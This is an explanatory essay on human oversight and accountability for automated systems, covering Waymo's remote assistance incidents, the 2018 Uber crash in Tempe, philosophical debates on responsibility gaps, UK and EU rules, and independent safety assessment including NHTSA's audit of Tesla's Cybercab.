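Waymo's driverless taxis have no overseer on board, but the company has remote assistance agents. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explained that these agents don't monitor cars continuously and can't drive them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent may confirm what a camera shows, check that a car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The driving software stays in control and can reject the advice. It usually resolves the question before an agent replies.

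A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. It can also prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph to get off a fast road, although as of that letter nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more power, letting them drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars, with fewer cars per agent when part of the fleet is parked. Half the agents work in the Philippines and half in the United States. Agents retrain every six months, and any who make a mistake lose their certification until they have had further training. An outside firm audited the programme in 2025. Waymo would not say how often its cars request help, and neither would any of the six other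 companies Senator Edward J. Markey asked, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents are too few to be safe.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these agents have some power but see only the situations in which the car requests help. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help, and no agent is watching. Remote assistance therefore addresses only cases where the software registers uncertainty, and Waymo's safety case has to deal with confident mistakes by other means. Waymo would largely agree, since it presents the software as the only driver and the agents as a source of extra information.

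Agents can also give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

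Because of the incident, Senator Markey's office doubted that the software ignores dangerous advice. The doubt is reasonable, but the software can reject some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. When an agent suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. Here the software requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it was poorly placed to detect a wrong answer. A second agent could have checked the reply, or the car could have stayed stopped whenever its own cameras suggested a stop arm, though either change would have meant more waiting.

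### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the reply. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

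Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars kept operating for several hours. At about 5 p.m. their requests to agents rose far above the usual number, replies slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. As Waymo points out, the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many involved waiting for an agent.

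*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because Waymo had stopped taking passengers but still had hundreds of cars on the street. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on calls without an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

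It is unclear from the published numbers why the agents fell behind. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had produced one request, spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., the agents would have received about 11 a minute. With 70 agents, the number Waymo gave two months later, each would have received one every six or seven minutes. That is manageable for people who normally answer within seconds, even with other cities to serve. The requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer than usual to answer, or needed a certification that few agents held. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Waymo has not released the data needed to tell which is right.

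Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Testing one car at one dark signal would have found nothing wrong, because the failure appeared only when hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once. *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticises Waymo for a signal delay of 250 milliseconds to its overseas agents, compared with 150 milliseconds within the United States. On the night of the power cut, cars waited minutes for an answer, so the queue delayed them far more than the agents' distance did.

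Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the need for agents. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and the company can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars request help less often. This should prevent another such jam, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once considered prudent, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark intersections well on their own. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although Waymo hasn't said how many involved an agent.

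Even an agent who answers at once can't move a car with a flat battery. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stalled in San Francisco before the fireworks. Several had run out of battery power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. According to The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the city's emergency department complained that the cars remained in place for two hours.

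### Testing oversight before relying on it

A regulator could check oversight with a checklist or an experiment, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. It takes little effort to use and would catch a hospital that had no stop button. But the invented sepsis ward would pass, and so might the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, who followed bad advice despite their training. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company can justify it afterwards.

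To test whether overseers catch the sepsis software's errors, the hospital could mix wrong recommendations into simulated cases and record the detection and false-alarm rates. The test should use the doctors who will do the job, give them their usual number of patients, and include some sessions near the end of a night shift. Some of the wrong recommendations should be for patients with incomplete records, because an overseer who is good at spotting absurd doses may miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

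A realistic test of this kind takes a lot of time. With one error per 100 outputs, a doctor has to review 3,000 outputs to meet 30 errors, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. Raising the rate to one in ten cuts this to five hours, but a doctor who meets an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than one who meets them rarely, so the test will overstate how well doctors catch errors in normal use. Langer and colleagues add that results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. For safety-critical use, it makes more sense to require the experiment whenever the safety case relies on a human to catch a particular error. If doctors catch half the planted errors, the safety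 case should assume they will catch only half in use, and the developer has to deal with the rest in some other way.

For a fleet of cars, the test also has to cover capacity. San Francisco has asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to rehearse them with city agencies, on paper and sometimes on the road. Waymo opposes basing new rules on the power cut, arguing that its cars handled most dark signals correctly and that it has already made improvements. The city's case is stronger here, because the next emergency may not involve traffic lights. A commentary at Stanford CIS, a centre at the university's law school, calls for plans that allow for overwhelmed assistants and lost communications. Waymo's cars are supposed to pull over safely if they lose contact with the assistants. A rehearsal could cut the connection to a few dozen cars at once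 and record how many of them block the road.

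## Blame without control

If tests show that doctors on a ward catch only half of the software's errors, it seems unfair to blame one of them for missing an error. Everyone who worked on the product may have a similar excuse. Some philosophers conclude that after certain accidents there is nobody we can fairly blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

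1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine behaves, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
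3. With a machine that learns during use, nobody has enough control. The manufacturer can't predict what it will learn, and the operator often can't supervise it.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

A candle illustrates the second premise. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift changed its own settings after installation, in ways nobody could have foreseen.

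Most of Matthias's evidence supports the third premise. An engineer can read and correct a rule in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, so engineers can only infer what it has learned by testing it. Some systems learn by trial and error while in use, so they have to make mistakes to improve. Supervision fails when the machine acts too fast or has more information than the person watching it. He also thinks society won't give up these machines, so law and morality will have to deal with the gap.

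### Objections to the premises

One objection to the first premise is that people often have to answer for harm they could not have prevented. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it. Many of the engineers, testers and users involved in a driverless-car crash could meet both conditions, so Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsible people instead of a responsibility gap.

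Other philosophers deny that the blameless driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Even if Kiener is right, much of Matthias's conclusion still holds, because the driver would have to explain himself but nobody should blame or punish him.

The third premise is weaker. Earlier control can be enough for blame, as with a drunk driver who can't steer properly but chose to drink before driving. A developer who can't control what the sepsis software recommends tonight could still have controlled whether to release it. Matthias replies that statistical knowledge of a machine's behaviour does not guarantee that it will avoid errors. But safety engineers never have that guarantee. If the developer knows that 1% of recommendations are dangerous, it can decide whether that rate is acceptable even though it doesn't know which patients will be affected, and we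 can blame it if the decision is reckless.

Matthias's own examples are compatible with this reply. He describes software for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, a deliberate choice that they can be asked to justify. He also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without adequate warnings. His argument is strongest for products that keep learning in use. If a developer instead trains a version, tests it and releases it unchanged, as a safety case normally assumes, someone has had a chance to examine the product before it causes harm.

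Some accidents will still happen even when everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the failure. Society already has ways of dealing with these, and Matthias mentions taxation and insurance. Victims may need compensation and an explanation even when nobody deserves punishment.

### One gap or several

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that AI creates no such gap, because our practices of holding responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. The paper therefore opposes both those who want to halt AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it. The argument is plausible for practices such as demanding an explanation or correcting a fault. It is less convincing for punishment, since correcting a machine does not punish anyone.

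Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps can exist but welcomes some of them. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, any choice will wrong someone, and leaving it to a machine could spare a doctor the burden. However, somebody still has to choose the rule the machine applies, and a hospital could easily use Danaher's argument to avoid explaining a bad rule.

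For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, the debate runs together several problems:

- A culpability gap exists when people cause harm but each has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own decisions to each other. A doctor might be unable to tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis.
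- A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor's software shaped the decision.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm.

Learning machines are only one cause of culpability gaps. Bureaucracies and companies produced them long before AI, through the problem of many hands, and Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, ask whether the whole debate is "old wine in new bottles". Distinguishing the kinds of gap is useful because each needs a different remedy. Insurance can compensate a victim without closing any of the other gaps, and software that explains its recommendations doesn't help a tired doctor who has no time to read the explanations. Active responsibility matters most for safety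 because it concerns what people do before anyone is hurt. Blame affects it too, since people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to be careful.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted a human to remain in charge of decisions to kill. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted a definition precise enough for engineers and applied the idea to products such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

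The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that stops for pedestrians only at marked crossings would fail in a similar way, because the reason to stop is that a person is in the road. Engineers can also meet the condition by changing the surroundings, such as by building separate lanes for cars that can't safely share the road with cyclists.

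The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control. The invented hospital had the same problem, since the safety officer knew that records could omit fluid but the doctor was responsible for the dose.

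Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the definition doesn't say how reliably a system has to respond, and that people can disagree about whose reasons count. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, so meeting the conditions helps to identify a responsible person but doesn't make the use acceptable.

### The moral crumple zone

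Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which the public blames somebody too readily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

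One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. French investigators discussed the sensors, the feedback and the crew's training as well as the pilots' errors, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it, though not yet on this aircraft.

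Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and blame went mainly to the manufacturer. The operators could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

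A responsibility gap can lead to a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, note that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

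| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking could not prevent it |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
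| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. She told investigators she had been monitoring the car's display. Records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip, and that she had not touched the display near the time of the crash. Investigators found that she had a clear view and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

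The investigators also found serious failings at the company. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). It banned phone use and pointed a camera at the operator, but rarely checked the recordings. The operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her performance. The NTSB found that her distraction was a typical effect of the complacency that automation produces, and that Uber had done too little to counter it.

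Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The companies had technical reasons for this, including possible interference between the two sets of radar. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

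Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish, writing before the indictment, had already noticed that blame was falling on the operator. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. It was fair to blame her, because she had a working brake and a clear view. Unlike the Air France pilots, who were trying to save their aircraft, she broke a rule that protected other people's lives. But she was not the only one at fault. Uber had 254 operators doing a monotonous job in Tempe and could predict that some would stop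 watching, even if nobody could predict which one or when.

Matthias's argument fits the crash badly for the same reason. Uber knew that its system was still under development and would make mistakes, so it could have kept the second operator without foreseeing this particular one. Meaningful human control is a better guide to what was missing. The software failed to track the most obvious reason to brake. Uber expected the operator to make up for this, but she relied on the car. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. These changes would protect pedestrians even when an operator is careless, which prosecuting one person cannot do.

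### Britain's two routes in 2026

Uber is now involved in a similar arrangement in London, where on 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in cars driven by software from the British company Wayve. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving.

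Passengers and police thus have an obvious person to hold responsible, and that person has a brake. But the driver has the same tedious job as the operator in Tempe. Whether it is fair to blame the driver for a crash depends on factors the companies mostly control: the length of shifts, how well they monitor drivers' attention, and whether the software gives drivers time to correct its mistakes.

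The other route is the driverless permit scheme, which opened in May. The government grants the permit, but Transport for London must consent. By 4 September, no company had completed even the first stage in London. With no driver to pass responsibility to, the company must itself meet the conditions of its permit. It must also take on the driver's other duties. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) says the committee had heard no convincing plan for protecting passengers during an assault or a medical emergency.

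Under the permanent scheme, the authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator will share these duties. *Driverless trucks and vans*, a guide by the law firm Weightmans, raises the question of who must make sure that a van is fit to set out if mud covers its sensor. A driver would once have noticed the mud when walking around the vehicle. In a driverless fleet, the decision depends on the company's inspections and records.

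### The user-in-charge

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, some cars will drive themselves for part of a journey with a person on board who can take over. That person is the "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged and they are in a position to control the car but are not doing so. The user-in-charge will not commit an offence because of the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light.

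The immunity has several exceptions:

- The car may issue a "transition demand", telling the user to take control. Once the transition period has ended, the user is liable again, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain of its own safety requirements.
- A user who voluntarily leaves the car is liable for where it is parked or stopped.
- The user is liable for unpaid tolls and road charges.
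- The immunity does not apply if the user deliberately tampers with the car to engage the feature where it is not authorised, or knows that someone else has done so.

The immunity also covers only the manner of driving, not offences that concern the driver's own condition or qualifications. For most other purposes the user still counts as the driver. A user who takes back control and then drives carelessly is liable for the result. In court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended.

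Nobody can claim this immunity yet, because it applies only in authorised vehicles and the government has not authorised any. Wayve's drivers in London, who watch the road, are therefore responsible for how their cars drive. Once vehicles are authorised, a user-in-charge will generally not be responsible, even when not watching the road.

The immunity therefore protects well against crumple zones, provided that the regulator authorises only cars that can drive safely without a person watching. Uber's test car could not have met that standard. The transition demand is the weakest point because it returns responsibility to someone who may have been reading for an hour. The Air France crash shows how badly even trained pilots can handle a sudden return of control. A short transition period would make the user liable before they understood the situation.

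### Naming a person and binding the organisation

Incentives are one reason to name an individual. A company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but a manager whose career is at risk will want to see the evidence before approving a change. If Uber had needed a named manager to approve removing the second operator and give written reasons, that manager would have had to explain how one person could stay alert.

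A named person also gives victims and regulators a point of contact. If Kiener is right that many people are answerable, each of them may refer a bereaved family to another. Naming one person doesn't make the others innocent, but that person must find out what happened and reply. The role can also make it easier to object to a release, because colleagues expect the accountable person to do so but may see a junior engineer who objects as difficult.

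Duties on the organisation are necessary because it controls most of the conditions that make accidents likely. In the Tempe case, the company chose the number of operators in the car, how often to check the recordings, and whether the car could brake in an emergency. An organisation's duties also continue when staff leave, and it can usually pay more compensation than an employee can. These duties discourage it from dismissing one employee and continuing as before.

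The organisation's duties should come first, and they may be enough for harm that builds up from many small decisions, such as the gradual understaffing of a remote-assistance centre. Prosecuting whichever manager approved the last staffing cut would be arbitrary. An individual duty makes sense when one person makes an identifiable decision and has the power to decide otherwise. Britain's nominated individual, who answers for the information a company gives the government, roughly fits.

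Both the organisation and the individual should be accountable when the organisation sets the conditions but one person can still stop the danger. A driver who watches television at the wheel should be held accountable, and so should a company that never checks whether its drivers are watching the road. For a driverless van, the operating company should have to maintain the sensors and provide enough inspectors, and a named fleet manager should have the power to keep a dirty van in the depot even if deliveries will be late.

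## When an outside assessor is needed, and what makes one independent

A fleet manager can see mud on a driverless van's sensor but depends on the developer's reports to learn of most other faults. The developer knows the product best but also earns money when it goes on sale. Even an honest developer may miss a hazard that an outsider would notice within a day, such as the sepsis software never receiving the ambulance notes.

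### Parties and levels of independence

Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, a customer examines it, such as a hospital testing software before buying it. In a third-party assessment, a body that neither supplies nor uses the product examines it, and only such a body is an outside assessor. A hospital's own assessment is valuable because its staff know the wards. But a single hospital can rarely insist on seeing training data, and managers who have already promised savings from the software may not want to find a fault.

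An assessment also differs from an audit. According to definitions quoted in The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an assessment is an evidence-based investigation to judge how much safety a system achieves, while an audit examines whether procedures match the plan, suit their purpose and work in practice. A developer could therefore follow an excellent test procedure exactly, pass the audit and still have an unsafe product.

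Both definitions come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the controller that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. The standard has three levels of independence. An independent person took no part in the work under review and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has its own management and resources. IEC (1997) recommends a minimum level according to the harm a failure could do and how unfamiliar the design is:

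| Worst typical consequence | Familiar, simpler design | New or more complex design |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A company that settles for a less independent assessor should write down why. Whatever their level of independence, assessors must have access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information, hardware and software. They must assess the system before the hazards are present, and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

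A parallel table applies the same pattern to "safety integrity levels" (SILs), four grades of how reliably a safety function must work. The current edition dates from 2010 and still ties independence to these levels, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). Intertek warns that companies often learn late in a project that an arrangement good enough for SIL 2 does not satisfy SIL 3. The warning is plausible, though Intertek sells such assessments and so has an interest in companies taking the rule seriously.

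The standard lets a large firm use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. ABB's *Functional safety assessment* (2009) describes how the company assessed the work of its engineering centres, which set up safety controllers for industrial plants. For SIL 1 and 2, someone in the same centre but outside the design team could assess the work, and a separate safety centre within ABB approved the report. For SIL 3, the safety centre directed the assessment. ABB used the standard's column for familiar designs, on the grounds that its engineers had built similar systems before from certified parts and that the designs contained little or no novelty.

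Few AI developers could say the same. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all, because nobody can specify or check a trained system as the standard demands. IEC and its sister body ISO are developing a standard for AI in safety functions. In the meantime, the developer of the sepsis software can't claim to comply with IEC 61508, but it can use the standard's scale and should choose the row carefully. The risk of several deaths points to the third row and, for a new design, to an independent organisation. A single wrong dose kills one patient, which would fit the second row, but the same fault is present in every hospital that installed the same version, and several patients could die before anyone connects the cases.

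### A test for outside assessment

These grades are based on a rough calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the product has a dangerous fault that the developer's own assessment missed, *d* the probability that an outside assessor would find it, and *H* the harm the fault would do before it was discovered in use. The expected benefit of the outside assessment is *p* × *d* × *H*, and the assessment is worthwhile if this exceeds its cost.

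Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 5%, *d* is 40% and *H* is ten deaths. The assessment then prevents 0.2 deaths on average. If society will pay £2 million to prevent a death, it is worth up to £400,000. For a familiar product with a *p* of 0.5%, the figure falls to £40,000, which might not cover the assessor's fee. Nobody knows *p* accurately for a new product, but the sum shows which facts matter:

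- Severity and reversibility determine *H*. Harm is greater when it is permanent, and also when nobody would notice the fault for months or could withdraw the product quickly.
- Novelty raises *p*, because engineers list hazards largely from past experience.
- A conflict of interest raises *p* too. A team with a launch date to meet may stop looking once its tests come out well.
- A material change in the software or its operating scope makes the old value of *p* obsolete, since the assessor's verdict covered a particular version in particular conditions.

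The sum does not account for consent. A developer has no right to accept a risk for a pedestrian, so someone who does not profit from the product should examine the evidence on her behalf, even if the sum is close to zero.

An outside assessor should examine a product before use if its failure could kill or permanently injure someone and at least one of these conditions holds: the design is new, the people exposed have not consented, or those who approve the release gain from it and nobody independent can block it. The assessor should return after any material change. In other cases, an independent person or department within the company is enough. This rule deliberately covers most commercial AI products that can kill, and it exempts those that can do only minor harm.

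### Three products, three answers

A warehouse buys a cart that uses AI to follow workers around. It moves at walking pace, and a mechanical bumper cuts the motor on contact, so the worst likely outcome is a bruised shin. The cart does not need an outside assessor. A colleague from another team can review it, mainly by checking that the bumper works whatever the software does. If the warehouse later doubles the cart's speed or loads it with half a tonne of glass, it will need an outside assessor.

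The sepsis software needs an outside assessor before any doctor acts on its recommendations. Its mistakes can kill patients, its design is new, and many patients with sepsis are too ill to consent. The developer is also paid for each installation. The assessor should visit a ward as well, because examining the software alone would not reveal the missing ambulance notes.

The third product is a driverless taxi that an outside assessor has already accepted and whose developer now wants to install a new release. If the release only corrects the position of one stop sign on the map, an internal check is enough. If it lets the cars use freeways or drive in fog, the assessor should reassess the taxi, because the earlier evidence came from slower roads or clearer weather. A retrained vision model is harder to classify, because it may behave differently anywhere in the city even if it fits the same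 interface as the old one. The developer should treat it as a material change unless it has agreed with the assessor beforehand on tests that would show otherwise. A developer in a hurry that decides alone which changes are material will classify very few that way.

### Assessment before use in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a "notified body" is an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, developers assess their own compliance for most systems on the Act's own high-risk list. The main exception is biometric systems, which need a notified body if the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. Products with their own safety law follow the procedure in that law. For example, the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body for software whose advice on treatment could cause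 death.

The sepsis software would therefore get an outside check. Software that ranks emergency calls, and so determines who gets the first ambulance, is on the Act's own list. Its developer can assess it alone unless it also counts as a medical device. A wrong ranking can kill a caller, just as a wrong dose can kill a patient, and the caller has not consented either. On the test above, both products need an outside assessor.

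Where a notified body is necessary, the developer usually chooses it and pays its fee. The 2026 amendments move some work to a public authority, which the developer can't choose. Orrick explains that the European Commission's AI Office will, with some exceptions, be responsible for the conformity assessment of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Britain uses government assessors for pilot schemes for driverless vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* sets out what the assessors examine before a vehicle may run without a safety driver: the vehicle, its driving system, the way the company operates it and any passenger service. This includes cyber security, software updates and operational management, so in principle the assessors could find a shortage of remote assistants as well as a faulty sensor. The agency expects long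 discussions with companies before they apply.

Trials with a safety driver fall under a code of practice instead. This makes sense only if the driver is a reliable safeguard, and the Tempe crash is a reason to ask for evidence of that. Government assessors also have a conflict of interest. The ministers they work for have invited companies to run these pilots and want the pilots to succeed, so rejecting an applicant could embarrass both the government and the company.

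### Self-certification and the Cybercab

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then put them on the road without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards, as it did with Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service with a few Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and the agency opened an "audit query" the same day. The query covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

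A week later NHTSA sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, puts the amount at stake at $139 million. One request concerns a standard that requires a foot control for the driver to work the brakes, which the Cybercab appears not to have. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and then marked its entire reply confidential.

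According to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, the public can read a 30-page guide for emergency crews but nothing on how Tesla certified the Cybercab's brakes. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the rest of Tesla's response stays secret. By early November, the agency had not said that the Cybercab violates any standard.

In International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*, Philip Koopman predicts that Tesla might rely on a "creative interpretation" of the rules that regulators would need years to resolve, while the cars drive on public roads. Former NHTSA officials expect that the courts may have to decide the dispute and note that the agency has sometimes lost such cases. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox also certified a vehicle without manual controls, then withdrew its claim after NHTSA investigated. About a year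 later it received an exemption, which allows a company at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

The Cybercab may lack a legally required brake pedal, but that alone does not show that it is dangerous. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles that no human can drive. One reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is that a passenger could press the pedal and interfere with the driving system. The car would still have to stop within the same distance. The old rule remains in force until the agency finishes its rulemaking, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) notes.

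The bigger weakness is that the standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none of them tests whether software can drive safely through a city. Tesla could win every point in the query without showing an outsider that the Cybercab reliably notices cyclists. By the test above, the car needed an outside assessor before 3 September, chiefly for the driving software, which the query barely covers.

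In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary US programme to evaluate and oversee vehicles with automated driving systems. Independent assessors were essential to the plan. Participants would have reported to the agency and published information in return for possible exemptions from federal standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. It had hoped to oversee a large share of driverless operations but concluded that few companies would join.

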